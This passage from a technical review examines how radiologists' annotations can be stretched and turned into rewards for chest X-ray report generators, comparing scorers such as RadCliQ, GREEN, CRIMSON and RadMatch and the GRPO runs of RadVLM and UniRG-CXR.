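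The calculation assumes that graders make independent mistakes. If one radiologist grades all 300 pairs and dislikes long reports, more pairs from that radiologist will only strengthen the model's bias against long reports. Dividing the pairs among several radiologists reduces this bias and requires no extra grading.

It also assumes that the learner starts with no prior knowledge. A reward model or judge built from a large language model already associates a missed pneumothorax with danger, so a few labels may be enough to adjust the weight it gives each error. Most ways of stretching expert labels rely on such prior knowledge.

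### More training pairs from each reading

Graders spend much of their time reading, so asking them for more detail may add little time. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) measured this on general text. Annotators took 419 seconds to choose the better of two long responses and 455 seconds when they also marked passages. Each disliked passage yielded an extra synthetic preference pair, so a comparison produced an average of 10.4 pairs instead of one, which works out to 44 seconds per pair.

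The same approach might suit radiology, since RadEvalExpert's candidates averaged almost four significant errors each. However, ten pairs from two reports concern the same patient and reflect the same grader's opinion, so they provide less information about radiologists' preferences in general than ten pairs from different patients would.

### Synthetic errors

Developers can also insert errors into a correct report, then use the original as the chosen report in a preference pair and the altered copy as the rejected one. Because they decide which errors to insert, this is the most direct way to make up for the shortage of rare errors. For example, they can copy any reference report that mentions a pneumothorax and change the copy to deny it.

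Rao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ReXErr*, built a method of this kind for chest X-rays. They drew up the list of errors with three board-certified radiologists, using annotated reports from an existing generator as a guide. GPT-4o then inserted errors of three types into each MIMIC-CXR report, one type from each row of this table:

| Group | Error types |
|---|---|
| Added content | A device that isn't there; a false finding; denial of a real finding |
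| Altered details | Name of a device; position of a device; severity; location; measurement |
| Language | Contradiction; repeated sentence; wrong word that sounds the same; typing error |

GPT-4o can alter a device only if the report mentions one, so a keyword search first checks which details are present. The method gives extra weight to details that few reports contain. Even so, altered measurements appear in only 6% of the training reports, compared with 33% for denied findings.

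A clinician reviewed 100 altered reports and judged that 83 could plausibly have been written by a person or an AI model, while the other 17 contained implausible errors. The method also sometimes changed a fact in the findings but not in the impression. In one report, a breathing tube ended 4.3 mm above the windpipe's fork in the findings but 4.3 cm above it in the impression.

Rao and colleagues suggest using such reports as negative examples in reinforcement learning, but they did not train a generator on them. The language errors could harm such training. Half of the altered reports contain a typing error or a sound-alike word such as "know" for "no", so a model trained to tell chosen from rejected reports could often succeed by checking the spelling, without learning anything about the image. A developer should probably leave out the language errors, except for the contradictions and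 repetitions that generators also produce.

The method also depends on the inserted errors resembling real ones. Sun, Teichman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*. They fine-tuned a language model to detect errors, using reports with errors that GPT-4 had inserted, then ran both it and GPT-4 on 55,339 real chest X-ray reports. The two models agreed on an error in 606 reports. Two radiologists checked 200 of these. Both confirmed the error in 99, and at least one did in 163.

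Training on synthetic errors therefore carried over to real reports fairly well, although the check couldn't measure how many errors the models missed. The quality of the inserted errors varied by type. Radiologists who reviewed a sample agreed that GPT-4 had inserted the intended kind of error in 95% of the left-right cases but only 63% of the negations. Denying a real finding is among the most dangerous errors, so a developer should check the negations first.

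Synthetic errors don't come with reliable severity grades either, as the planted errors in Corbière and colleagues' CT reports showed. The radiologists also logged, on average, only 70% to 84% as many errors in those reports as the language model had planted.

### Tuning a judge on expert scores

A few hundred or a few thousand expert grades can go further if they train an automated judge, which then grades the rest. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* shows how much agreement with experts different numbers of labels can buy. These are its results on the RaTE-Eval test set:

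| Method | Expert-scored reports used | Kendall's $\tau$ with experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini with instructions only | 0 | 0.445 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with random examples in the prompt | 10 | 0.487 |
| Regression that combines three judges' outputs | 500 | 0.509 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-30B | 1,486 | 0.578 |

The underlying models differ, so the table doesn't isolate what each label adds. The best judge without any labels, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.463, and the fine-tuned model beat it by 25%. The fine-tuned model outputs only a score between 0 and 1. It graded the test set in 36 seconds, while Claude took about 22 minutes. That difference would matter for a reward that GRPO computes a million times.

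Ten example chest X-ray reports from RadEvalExpert worked as well (0.490) as ten from RaTE-Eval itself, which suggests that part of the gain came from showing the judge how to use the scale. The examples may not have taught it much about severity.

The fine-tuned judge did poorly on other data, with a $\tau$ of 0.185 on RadEvalExpert's findings sections. GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.371 there without any examples, and 0.561 when its score was a plain count of errors. RadEvalExpert differs from RaTE-Eval in its imaging, its generators and what the experts recorded (error counts instead of an overall score), so it is unclear which difference caused the poor result. A generator's reports also change during training and become less like the ones its judge learned from. Until someone tests a tuned judge on successive versions of one generator, its in-domain score is weak evidence that it will stay accurate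 when used as a reward.

### Choosing which reports to label

Choosing report pairs at random wastes expert time on pairs whose order is obvious. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information a label gives about the gap in quality between two reports is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of preferring the first. This product is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.05 when $p$ is 0.95, so a radiologist's label gives about five times as much information on a pair that looks evenly matched as on one whose order looks nearly certain.

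A reward model can give each of two reports a 50% chance of being better for two reasons. The reports may be equally good, in which case radiologists will disagree about them and a label will teach the generator little. Or one may be better, but the model can't predict which. To separate these cases, a developer can fit several reward models on different parts of the existing labels. If all of them predict about 50%, the reports are probably similar in quality. If one gives the first report a 90% chance of being better and another gives the second report 90%, a radiologist's label would show which prediction is right. The models might disagree this way if one had learned to penalise a missed pneumothorax and the other to penalise false findings.

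*RadAnnotate* (2026) suggests how much expert time could be saved in a related task, labelling the medical terms in reports. A language model labels the reports it is confident about, and experts label the rest. For 10,000 reports, this would cut expert time from 333 hours to about 150, assuming two minutes per report. Grading errors is harder than labelling terms, so the saving might be smaller.

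Suppose radiologists review only the reports a scorer rates with low confidence. If the scorer fails to detect an omission, it will rate the report as fine with high confidence, and no radiologist will see it. A developer should therefore also send radiologists some randomly chosen reports.

### Correcting an automated score with a small sample

Randomly chosen reports have another use. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines many automated scores with a few expert ones. Suppose a scorer gives an error count $f_i$ to each of $N$ reports, and a radiologist gives a count $h_j$ to a random sample of $n$ of them. The corrected average is

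$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j - f_j).$$

The first term is the scorer's average over all the reports. The second is its average error, estimated from the reports the radiologist also graded.

For example, suppose a scorer finds an average of 1.20 significant errors per report across 10,000 reports. A radiologist grades 200 of these and finds 0.90 per report, while the scorer found 1.25 on the same 200. The correction is −0.35, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 reports is 0.85 errors per report.

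This estimate is more precise than the radiologist's 0.90 alone, provided that the scorer's mistakes vary less from report to report than the error counts do. If the standard deviation is 1.2 for the counts and 0.7 for the scorer's mistakes, the standard error falls from 0.085 to 0.051. Without the scorer, the radiologist would have to grade about 550 reports instead of 200 to get the same precision.

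More generally, if $N$ is large and the method weights the scorer optimally, the expert sample is as informative as one $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times its size, where $\rho$ is the correlation between scorer and radiologist. Corbière and colleagues' RadMatch scorer correlates at 0.82 to 0.90 with radiologists' counts on parts of ReXVal, which would make a sample as informative as one three to five times its size. At a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size would grow by only a third.

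The method assumes the sample is random. If the radiologist graded only cases that were difficult for the scorer, the correction would be too large for the rest, unless the developer knew each report's chance of selection and reweighted accordingly. The method also treats the radiologist's count as the truth, so it can't remove a strict grader's bias.

The overall correction does not affect training by itself, because subtracting 0.35 from every report's error count leaves every DPO pair and every GRPO advantage unchanged. It is mainly useful for checking whether a generator has improved between two points in training, when the scorer's bias may have changed along with the reports.

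A separate correction for each type of error would be more useful for the reward. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges* found that judges detect most inserted false findings but undercount omissions when a report has more than one. Suppose a random sample shows that a scorer finds 0.30 omissions per report where radiologists find 0.50, and 0.60 false findings where they find 0.40. A developer could multiply the penalty for omissions by 1.67 and the penalty for false findings by 0.67. Without this adjustment, training would push the generator towards leaving findings out. The adjustment only corrects the average, so the scorer will still miss particular omissions. Rare types of error would also require a much larger sample.

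### Whether more expert labels are worth the money

Hein and colleagues argue that training can work without new labels, because the existing reference reports already record what radiologists saw in the images. A scorer that has the reference only has to compare two texts, which is much easier than reading an X-ray.

RadMatch's results support this argument for finding errors. When radiologists reviewed its decisions on 60 CT and chest X-ray studies, they confirmed 93.6% of the errors it had counted by comparing candidate reports with reference reports. They saw its decisions before giving their own, which may have made them more likely to agree.

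But a reference doesn't show how serious it would be to get each finding wrong. In the same review, RadMatch graded 100 errors as significant, and radiologists agreed with only 75 of those grades. References can also omit visible findings or be wrong. For abnormal cases in the IND1 dataset, the original reports averaged 0.11 significant errors each and the generated reports 0.09, although on MIMIC-CXR the original reports had fewer.

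This reply is strongest for labels that radiologists make while looking at the image, because comparing texts cannot recover a finding that the reference omits. It is weaker for severity grades. On CT, RadMatch's agreement with individual radiologists about significant errors (0.45) was already as high as the radiologists' agreement with each other (0.40), so one more radiologist's grades might not improve on it. It would probably be better to have several radiologists agree on explicit rules for which findings matter in which patients, and to give those rules to the scorer. The value of the extra labels is still unknown because nobody has yet compared a generator trained with references alone to one that also had a few hundred severity grades or image-based corrections.

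## Error scorers built on radiologists' annotations and used as rewards

Developers can fit an error scorer's parameters to radiologists' error counts, or build the scorer around a language model and use the counts only to check it. This choice determines how much of the radiologists' judgement the scorer passes on to a generator. Of the six scorers below, only RadCliQ has parameters fitted to radiologists' counts. Two teams have since used RadCliQ or its components as the reward in GRPO, and one of them added an error counter called CheXprompt.

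### RadCliQ

RadCliQ predicts how many errors a radiologist would find in a candidate report. Yu and colleagues, who published it in 2023, fitted a linear regression from four automatic metrics (BLEU, BERTScore, CheXbert similarity and RadGraph F1) to radiologists' error counts. In outline,

$$\text{RadCliQ} = b_0 - \sum_k b_k z_k,$$

where $z_k$ is metric $k$ on a standardised scale and $b_k$ is the weight that the regression gave it. A lower score is better.

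The radiologists' annotations therefore determine only a few weights. The regression can raise the weight of RadGraph F1 relative to BERTScore, but it can't add information that the metrics lack. Falsely reporting a rib fracture or a pneumothorax changes one CheXbert label and a few RadGraph terms, so RadCliQ penalises the two errors about equally, regardless of how the radiologists graded them.

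Yu and colleagues also released ReXVal. Its counts are probably the ones they used in the regression, in which case ReXVal is not an independent test of RadCliQ.

### GREEN and MRScore

GREEN is a language model that learned to grade reports from GPT-4. Ostmeier and colleagues gave GPT-4 the six error categories of ReXVal and had it annotate 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports. They made the pairs in five ways, such as matching reports at random or changing the findings in a reference, and only a fifth of the candidates came from a report generator. They then fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model to reproduce GPT-4's annotations. The score is

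$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings} + \text{significant errors}},$$

or zero if no finding matches.

For the breathless patient in the section on conversion, Report A wrongly states that there is no pneumothorax but is right about the catheter, the effusion and the heart, so it scores $3/(3+1) = 0.75$. Report B gets all four right and adds three insignificant errors, which don't enter the formula, so it scores 1.

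GREEN's training used no radiologist labels. Ostmeier and colleagues used ReXVal both to choose which base model to fine-tune and to evaluate GREEN, so its measured agreement with ReXVal may be slightly inflated. GPT-4 with the same instructions agreed with the ReXVal radiologists about as well as GREEN did (a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.64 against 0.63). The smaller model therefore lost little agreement by imitating GPT-4, and most of its mistakes probably come from GPT-4.

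The radiologists' error scheme seems to help. When Ostmeier and colleagues asked GPT-4 which of two reports was better, it matched the radiologists' choice 23% of the time. When they computed the GREEN formula from GPT-4's error annotations, agreement rose to 68%. But 23% is so far below the 50% expected by chance that something else, perhaps GPT-4 declaring ties, must also have lowered it.

In *MRScore*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model of the kind used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, but with GPT-4 providing the feedback instead of humans. Radiologists helped them draw up seven error types with penalties that add up to 100. The penalty is 30 points for an inaccurate or missing impression, 20 for a wrong description of a lesion and 5 for a grammar mistake. Each type counts once, however many such errors the report contains.

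GPT-4 wrote a poor, a middling and a good report for each of 1,000 MIMIC-CXR references and scored them under this scheme, which left 2,994 usable reports. Liu and colleagues paired reports on the same reference and trained the model with the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r) - m\big).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with a margin $m$, the gap between the two GPT-4 scores (presumably rescaled, since the model's output lies between 0 and 1). Here $x$ is the reference report, not the image. The margin makes the model score a good report and a poor one further apart than two reports of similar quality, which an ordinary preference pair can't do.

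MRScore's penalties are a questionable guide for training. A report with an accurate description but no impression loses 30 points, while a report that puts a lesion in the wrong lung may lose only 20. Liu and colleagues used MRScore only to evaluate reports, not to train a generator.

Radiologists' ratings again served as a check. GPT-4's scores for 100 reports agreed with one radiologist's at a $\tau$ of 0.53. MRScore agreed much less well with a radiologist's ratings of 100 other reports, written by GPT-4V; $\tau$ was 0.25 in the paper's tables and 0.18 in its text. Liu and colleagues also used those GPT-4V reports to choose their base model.

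### CheXprompt, CRIMSON and RadMatch

The other three scorers prompt a large language model. CheXprompt, by Zambrano Chaves and colleagues, is the simplest. It has a general model, usually GPT-4, compare the candidate report with the reference report and count the errors.

CRIMSON adds severity. GPT-5.2 extracts the abnormal findings from both reports and gives each a weight of 1 if urgent, 0.5 if actionable but not urgent, 0.25 if not actionable, and 0 if expected or benign. Baharoon and colleagues wrote the rules for this with cardiothoracic radiologists. When the reference contains findings with some weight, the score is

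$$S = \frac{C - E_{\text{false}}}{W_{\text{ref}}},$$

where $W_{\text{ref}}$ is the total weight of the findings in the reference, $C$ is the credit for those the candidate also reports, and $E_{\text{false}}$ is the total weight of its false findings. A missed finding lowers the score by earning no credit. A further formula squeezes negative scores into the range from 0 to −1. If the reference has no findings with weight, a candidate without weighted false findings scores 1.

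A finding with the wrong details earns partial credit of $w^2/(w+E)$, where $w$ is the finding's weight and $E$ is the total weight of its significant errors of detail, at 0.5 each. An urgent pneumothorax reported on the wrong side earns about two-thirds of full credit ($1/1.5 \approx 0.67$). Baharoon and colleagues argue that such a report still draws the radiologist's attention to the finding. That is reasonable for a draft that someone will check against the image, but as a reward it penalizes the wrong side rather lightly, given that a doctor might drain the healthy side of the chest.

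RadMatch uses a language model to extract every finding from each report, including normal ones, and then match findings that describe the same thing. It uses rules and a second prompt to grade the differences and assign each error one of four levels of urgency, adapted from guidance by the American College of Radiology. The main score is the number of errors above the lowest level. Corbière and colleagues did not fit any parameters to radiologists' labels, but board-certified radiologists reviewed the examples in the prompts.

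Applying the published formulas to the invented case shows how the scorers differ. The third report is a normal template that a generator could produce without using the image: "No pneumothorax. No pleural effusion. Heart size is normal." The figures are calculated assuming an older patient, an urgent pneumothorax, and a weight of 0.25 each for a well-placed catheter and an old rib fracture.

| Report | GREEN | CRIMSON | RadMatch, significant errors |
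|---|---|---|---|
| A (denies the pneumothorax) | 0.75 | 0.20 | 1 |
| B (three insignificant errors) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Normal template | 0.67 | 0.00 | 1 |

All three scorers rank B first. But GREEN gives the template 0.67 for two correct normal statements, while CRIMSON gives it no credit for them. Since most sentences in a chest X-ray report describe normal findings, a generator can get a lot of reward from GREEN for stock phrases.

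CRIMSON's severity weights don't make a missed finding worse than a false one. Suppose an X-ray is otherwise normal and shows an urgent pneumothorax with probability $p$. A report that mentions it scores 1 if it is there and −0.5 if it isn't. A report that leaves it out scores 0 if it is there and 1 if it isn't. Mentioning it has the higher average score only if

$$p - 0.5(1-p) > 1-p, \qquad \text{that is, } p > 0.6.$$

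For a minor finding with a weight of 0.25, the threshold is about 0.55. A generator trained on this score would need a slightly higher probability for a pneumothorax than for a trivial finding before mentioning it, which is the reverse of what a clinician would want. GREEN and RadMatch weigh missed and false findings equally, so their threshold is about 0.5. In all three scorers, the radiologists' views on severity affect how much a finding counts, but not how readily a generator should mention it.

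### Agreement with radiologists

The last column gives Kendall's $\tau$ between each scorer and the radiologists' total error counts on ReXVal.

| Scorer | Labels used for fitting | Radiologists' labels used for checking | Agreement on ReXVal |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadCliQ | Radiologists' error counts | ReXVal | 0.61 |
| GREEN | GPT-4 annotations | ReXVal, 100 preferences | 0.63 |
| MRScore | GPT-4 scores | One radiologist's ratings of 100 reports | – |
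| CheXprompt | None | ReXVal | 0.76 |
| CRIMSON | None | ReXVal, RadPref, RadJudge | 0.65 |
| RadMatch | None | ReXVal, RadPref, RadEvalExpert, MetricEval-BodyCT | 0.79 |
| Another radiologist | – | – | 0.81 |

The CheXprompt figure comes from Ostmeier and colleagues, who list it under the name G-Rad, apparently an earlier name for the same method.

Part of RadMatch and CheXprompt's apparently large lead comes from the form of their scores. ReXVal's radiologists counted errors, so a scorer that outputs a count has an advantage over one that also credits correct findings. GREEN's own error count reaches 0.79, the same as RadMatch.

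The other scorers, like GREEN, do worse on generated reports. On RadEvalExpert, RadMatch's agreement on significant errors falls to 0.52, still more than twice that of the best earlier scorer. In the *MRScore* experiment with GPT-4V's reports, RadCliQ's agreement with the radiologist was only 0.19. That radiologist used a three-level rating instead of an error count, so the drop from 0.61 overstates the problem somewhat.

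Results on CT are weaker too. CRIMSON reaches only 0.35 for significant errors, below RadMatch's 0.45, but Baharoon and colleagues wrote CRIMSON's rules for chest X-rays, so CT is a hard test for it.

Baharoon and colleagues also report that CRIMSON ordered the reports correctly in all 30 cases of RadJudge, a test they built with three cardiothoracic radiologists. GREEN was correct in 10 cases and RadCliQ in 8. However, RadJudge's categories match CRIMSON's design principles, such as ignoring normal findings and adjusting for the patient's age. The result shows that CRIMSON applies these principles and the older scorers don't, but it is weaker evidence that CRIMSON would rank ordinary reports better.

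Most of these figures compare reports across patients, which is a more basic problem for training. A candidate report has more chances to be wrong for a patient with ten abnormalities than for a healthy one, so a scorer can agree fairly well with radiologists just by giving worse scores to complicated cases. CRIMSON's published correlations with ReXVal's significant errors, for example, range from 0.61 to 0.71, but each uses only one candidate report per patient.

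For GRPO and DPO, a scorer only has to identify the better of several reports on the same image, and it could do that poorly even with a $\tau$ of 0.6 on ReXVal. GREEN was not clearly better than chance on Ostmeier and colleagues' single-generator preference pairs, which come closest to testing this. CRIMSON and RadMatch did better at predicting rating differences on RadPref, but each RadPref pair comes from two different sources, and samples from most single generators are probably harder to tell apart.

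A scorer used as a reward also has to be fast. With 32 parallel workers on two consumer graphics cards, RadMatch takes about 0.6 seconds per chest X-ray report. At that rate, grading the 1.2 million reports in Gundersen and colleagues' GRPO run would take about 205 hours. Corbière and colleagues found that a single prompt to the same language model, asking only for the number of significant errors, agreed with radiologists about as well as RadMatch did (0.81 against 0.79 on ReXVal, and 0.42 against 0.45 on CT). A developer could use the single prompt as the reward and keep RadMatch for diagnosing errors. A very small model would not be accurate enough, since RadMatch's agreement on CT fell to 0.17 with a medical model of four billion parameters.

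To make a cheaper version of CRIMSON, Baharoon and colleagues fine-tuned MedGemma on GPT-5's annotations of 140,000 report pairs. For errors that both this model and a radiologist found, the two assigned the same severity 74% to 80% of the time, depending on the radiologist, compared with 75% to 82% for GPT-5.2.

Neither team used its scorer to train a report generator. In Corbière and colleagues' tests on CT, 38 of 41 runs of existing models left more significant errors than a fixed normal template written without the image. If RadMatch were the reward, a generator that did worse than the template could improve its reward by writing the template for every patient.

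### RadCliQ as the reward for RadVLM

Gundersen and colleagues used RadCliQ, with the sign reversed, as the GRPO reward for RadVLM, an eight-billion-parameter chest X-ray model. The model takes one frontal image and writes the findings. The team removed mentions of earlier scans, which the model doesn't receive, from the reference reports. They repeated the training with three other rewards: BERTScore, RadGraph F1 and GLEU, a word-overlap score similar to BLEU.

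| Reward | RadCliQ (lower is better) | RadGraph F1 | CheXbert F1, micro | CheXbert F1, macro | GREEN | Characters per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 1.14 | 19.0 | 49.0 | 30.5 | 29.1 | 207 |
| RadCliQ | 0.86 | 25.8 | 57.0 | 33.4 | 32.7 | 171 |
| BERTScore | 0.93 | 23.9 | 56.5 | 35.1 | 33.1 | 206 |
| GLEU | 0.92 | 25.3 | 56.0 | 35.1 | 33.7 | 209 |
| RadGraph F1 | 1.20 | 20.1 | 34.1 | 18.4 | 23.5 | 93 |

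The fall in RadCliQ from 1.14 to 0.86 shows that training improved the metric it targeted, but the fall is not evidence of better reports, because RadCliQ was both the reward and the test. RadGraph F1 and the CheXbert scores are also closely related to the reward.

GREEN is the fairest test in the table because it was not in the reward. It rose by a modest 3.6 points. For a report at the average score, that is a drop from about 2.4 to about 2.1 significant errors per matched finding.

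Training on RadCliQ raised the CheXbert micro F1 by 8.0 points but the macro F1 by only 2.9. Micro F1 pools all the labels, so common findings dominate it, while macro F1 weights all 14 labels equally. The smaller macro gain suggests that rare findings improved least, although they include some that radiologists would least want to miss. The final macro score of 33.4 is still below those of two older models, CheXagent-2 (38.7) and LLaVA-Rad (39.2).

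The comparison of rewards is also the best available check on whether RadCliQ's link to radiologists made a difference. GLEU contains no expert judgement, yet the model trained on it scored higher on GREEN and macro F1 than the one trained on RadCliQ. The RadCliQ model came first on four of the study's seven metrics, but three of these were RadCliQ itself, CheXbert micro F1 and RadGraph F1. On the fourth, ROUGE-L, it beat the GLEU model by 0.1.

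Gundersen and colleagues point out that longer reports can raise GREEN, which might explain part of GLEU's lead over RadCliQ. Length can't explain GLEU's gain over SFT, because the GLEU and SFT reports were almost equally long. It seems that much of the benefit came from rewarding whole reports for resembling the reference, and that the weights fitted to radiologists' error counts added little.

Training with RadGraph F1 as the only reward shortened the average report from 207 characters to 93 and lowered every score except RadGraph F1 itself. That score rose by only 1.1 points, compared with 6.8 when RadCliQ was the reward. The reward and the test used different versions of RadGraph F1, which may partly explain the small gain. RadCliQ includes RadGraph F1, so its other metrics must have prevented the same collapse, although reports still became 17% shorter with RadCliQ as the reward.

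No radiologist rated any of these models' reports. A radiologist might find the shorter reports more useful or think they leave out important details, and RadCliQ and GREEN scores are not enough to tell which.

### CheXprompt as a reward for UniRG-CXR

In *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) include an error counter in the reward. Their Microsoft Research model, UniRG-CXR, starts from the same eight-billion-parameter base model as RadVLM. They trained it on four public datasets with over 560,000 chest X-ray studies. It also receives the patient's previous image and report when available, so it has a fair chance of describing changes.

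After SFT, the reinforcement learning has two stages, both with GRPO and 16 reports per study. The first stage uses RadCliQ's components and their weights:

$$R_1 = 0.370\,\text{BERTScore} + 0.253\,\text{CheXbert similarity} + 0.377\,\text{RadGraph F1}.$$

The second stage adds a term for the number of errors $n$ that CheXprompt finds:

$$R_2 = R_1 + \frac{0.5}{n+1}.$$

This stage also penalizes KL divergence from the first-stage model. Each stage lasts one epoch, which is about nine million reports if both stages use all the studies.

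Under the error term, correcting an error raises the reward less when a report has more errors. Removing the only error adds 0.25, but going from five errors to four adds 0.017. Increasing BERTScore by 0.05 adds slightly more than 0.017. For the most complicated patients, the generator can therefore gain as much from wording that resembles the reference as from correcting an error.

The formula also does not weight errors by severity. If CheXprompt's count includes insignificant errors, report A, which wrongly states that there is no pneumothorax, gets 0.25 from the error term, while report B, with three insignificant errors, gets 0.125. Counting only significant errors would reverse the order, but Liu and colleagues describe the count simply as the number of errors.

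To test the error term, they trained a version without CheXprompt on MIMIC-CXR and tracked errors on 1,024 validation studies. Its error count fluctuated without a lasting improvement, while the count for the full version fell steadily. Rewarding RadCliQ's components therefore doesn't necessarily reduce the errors that CheXprompt counts. But CheXprompt was used both as a reward and to count the errors, so the experiment can't show whether a radiologist would also have found fewer errors.

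The same problem affects the comparison with other models, because UniRG-CXR was trained to lower CheXprompt's error count and MedVersa and MedGemma were not. By that count, 14.8% of UniRG-CXR's reports had four or more errors, against 32.3% for MedVersa and 43.5% for MedGemma, and 21.3% fell into the lowest band, against 16.1% and 3.1%. Liu and colleagues define this band as less than one error in the text but at most one in a caption, so it is unclear whether these reports were error-free. UniRG-CXR also beat earlier models on RaTEScore, which was not in its reward, but its data and base model also differ from theirs, so the reward may not explain the gain.

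Liu and colleagues justify their two-stage design with further experiments on MIMIC-CXR, scored by the reciprocal of RadCliQ. Dropping the KL penalty lowered the score by 2.4%, and merging the two stages without the penalty lowered it by 4.9%. Using a language model's judgement as the reward gave a score of 0.77, compared with 1.23 for the combined metrics. This measure favours a model trained on RadCliQ's components. The results therefore show how to get a good RadCliQ score, but a model trained on a language model's judgement could have written better reports and still scored lower.

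The strongest evidence comes from four board-certified radiologists, two in the United States, one in Canada and one in India, who graded reports that UniRG-CXR and three other models wrote for CheXpert Plus patients. They used the current and previous X-rays and the indication, without a reference report.

| Model | Overall (1–5) | Completeness (1–5) | Factual accuracy (1–5) | Errors per report | Significant false findings | Significant omissions |
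|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniRG-CXR | 3.92 | 3.98 | 4.32 | 2.49 | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5 | 3.77 | 3.81 | 3.77 | 2.58 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| MedVersa | 3.56 | 3.54 | 3.88 | 3.11 | 0.43 | 1.18 |
| MedGemma | 3.41 | 3.38 | 3.81 | 3.33 | 0.53 | 1.28 |

UniRG-CXR came first on every measure, so the model trained with this reward does well when radiologists judge it, not only on automated scores. Its lead over GPT-5 in total errors is only 4%, and the study may have been too small to establish this. Before rounding, the averages for significant errors are all multiples of 1/120, which suggests about 120 readings per model, for example 30 patients read by all four radiologists. If so, UniRG-CXR had 105 significant omissions and GPT-5 had 117, a gap that could easily be chance. UniRG-CXR's clearest advantage is in false findings, where the figures would be 35 and 59, a more convincing difference.

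Agreement between the radiologists averaged 0.54, which is moderate at best. This figure is a mean of three correlation measures, so it isn't directly comparable with the $\tau$ values above. The radiologists agreed slightly less on factual accuracy (0.52) than on completeness (0.56).

The radiologists' ratings also cast doubt on RadCliQ. They rated GPT-5 above MedVersa and MedGemma overall and found fewer errors in its reports, but RadCliQ ranked it well below both models on the two datasets that Liu and colleagues kept out of training. These results only partly conflict, because the patients were different and the radiologists did give GPT-5 the lowest mark for factual accuracy. However, GPT-5 is a general model that may not phrase its findings the way radiologists do, and three of RadCliQ's four components are sensitive to wording. Some of the reward in both GRPO runs may therefore have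 been for style.

UniRG-CXR still makes significant errors. It wrote "No pneumothorax" for a patient who had had surgery on the oesophagus and had a chest tube, and a radiologist marked this as a significant false statement. For an 89-year-old man, it reported only a small right pleural effusion and a right lung opacity. The radiologist counted six significant omissions, including a left effusion, an enlarged heart and a feeding tube. Across all the readings, UniRG-CXR made three significant omissions for every significant false finding, the highest ratio of the four models. The high ratio might come from the reward, but it could equally come from the base model or the training data.

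The radiologists did not grade the version without CheXprompt or the first-stage model. UniRG-CXR's good ratings could therefore come from SFT, the larger dataset, the previous images or RadCliQ's components. A blinded comparison of the first-stage and final models on the same patients would isolate the effect of the error term, and the team already had both models and a grading procedure.

### What reaches the generator

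A radiologist might judge that a missed pneumothorax is a serious error and an invented old rib fracture is not. That judgment must be preserved through two conversions before it can affect a report generator.

RadCliQ loses the radiologists' judgments of severity because its regression turns their error counts into weights for metrics that don't measure severity. GREEN distinguishes significant from insignificant errors, but GPT-4 made that distinction in its training data. CRIMSON and RadMatch preserve the most of the radiologists' judgment, because radiologists helped write or review the rules and examples that separate serious findings from trivial ones. None of the published training runs described here has yet used either one as the reward.

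Turning an error score into a reward can lose information that the score kept from the radiologists' annotations. UniRG-CXR's training used CheXprompt's error count without weighting errors by severity, and GRPO then compared each report's count only with the counts for other reports on the same image. The reward still generally favoured reports that mention what the reference report mentions and don't contradict it. Both GRPO runs suggest that this is useful, and radiologists liked the reports that UniRG-CXR produced.

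All six scorers compare the generated report with a reference report, so none can reward a correct finding that the reference omits. Each scorer also gives the generator a single number, so training does not reflect disagreement between radiologists.
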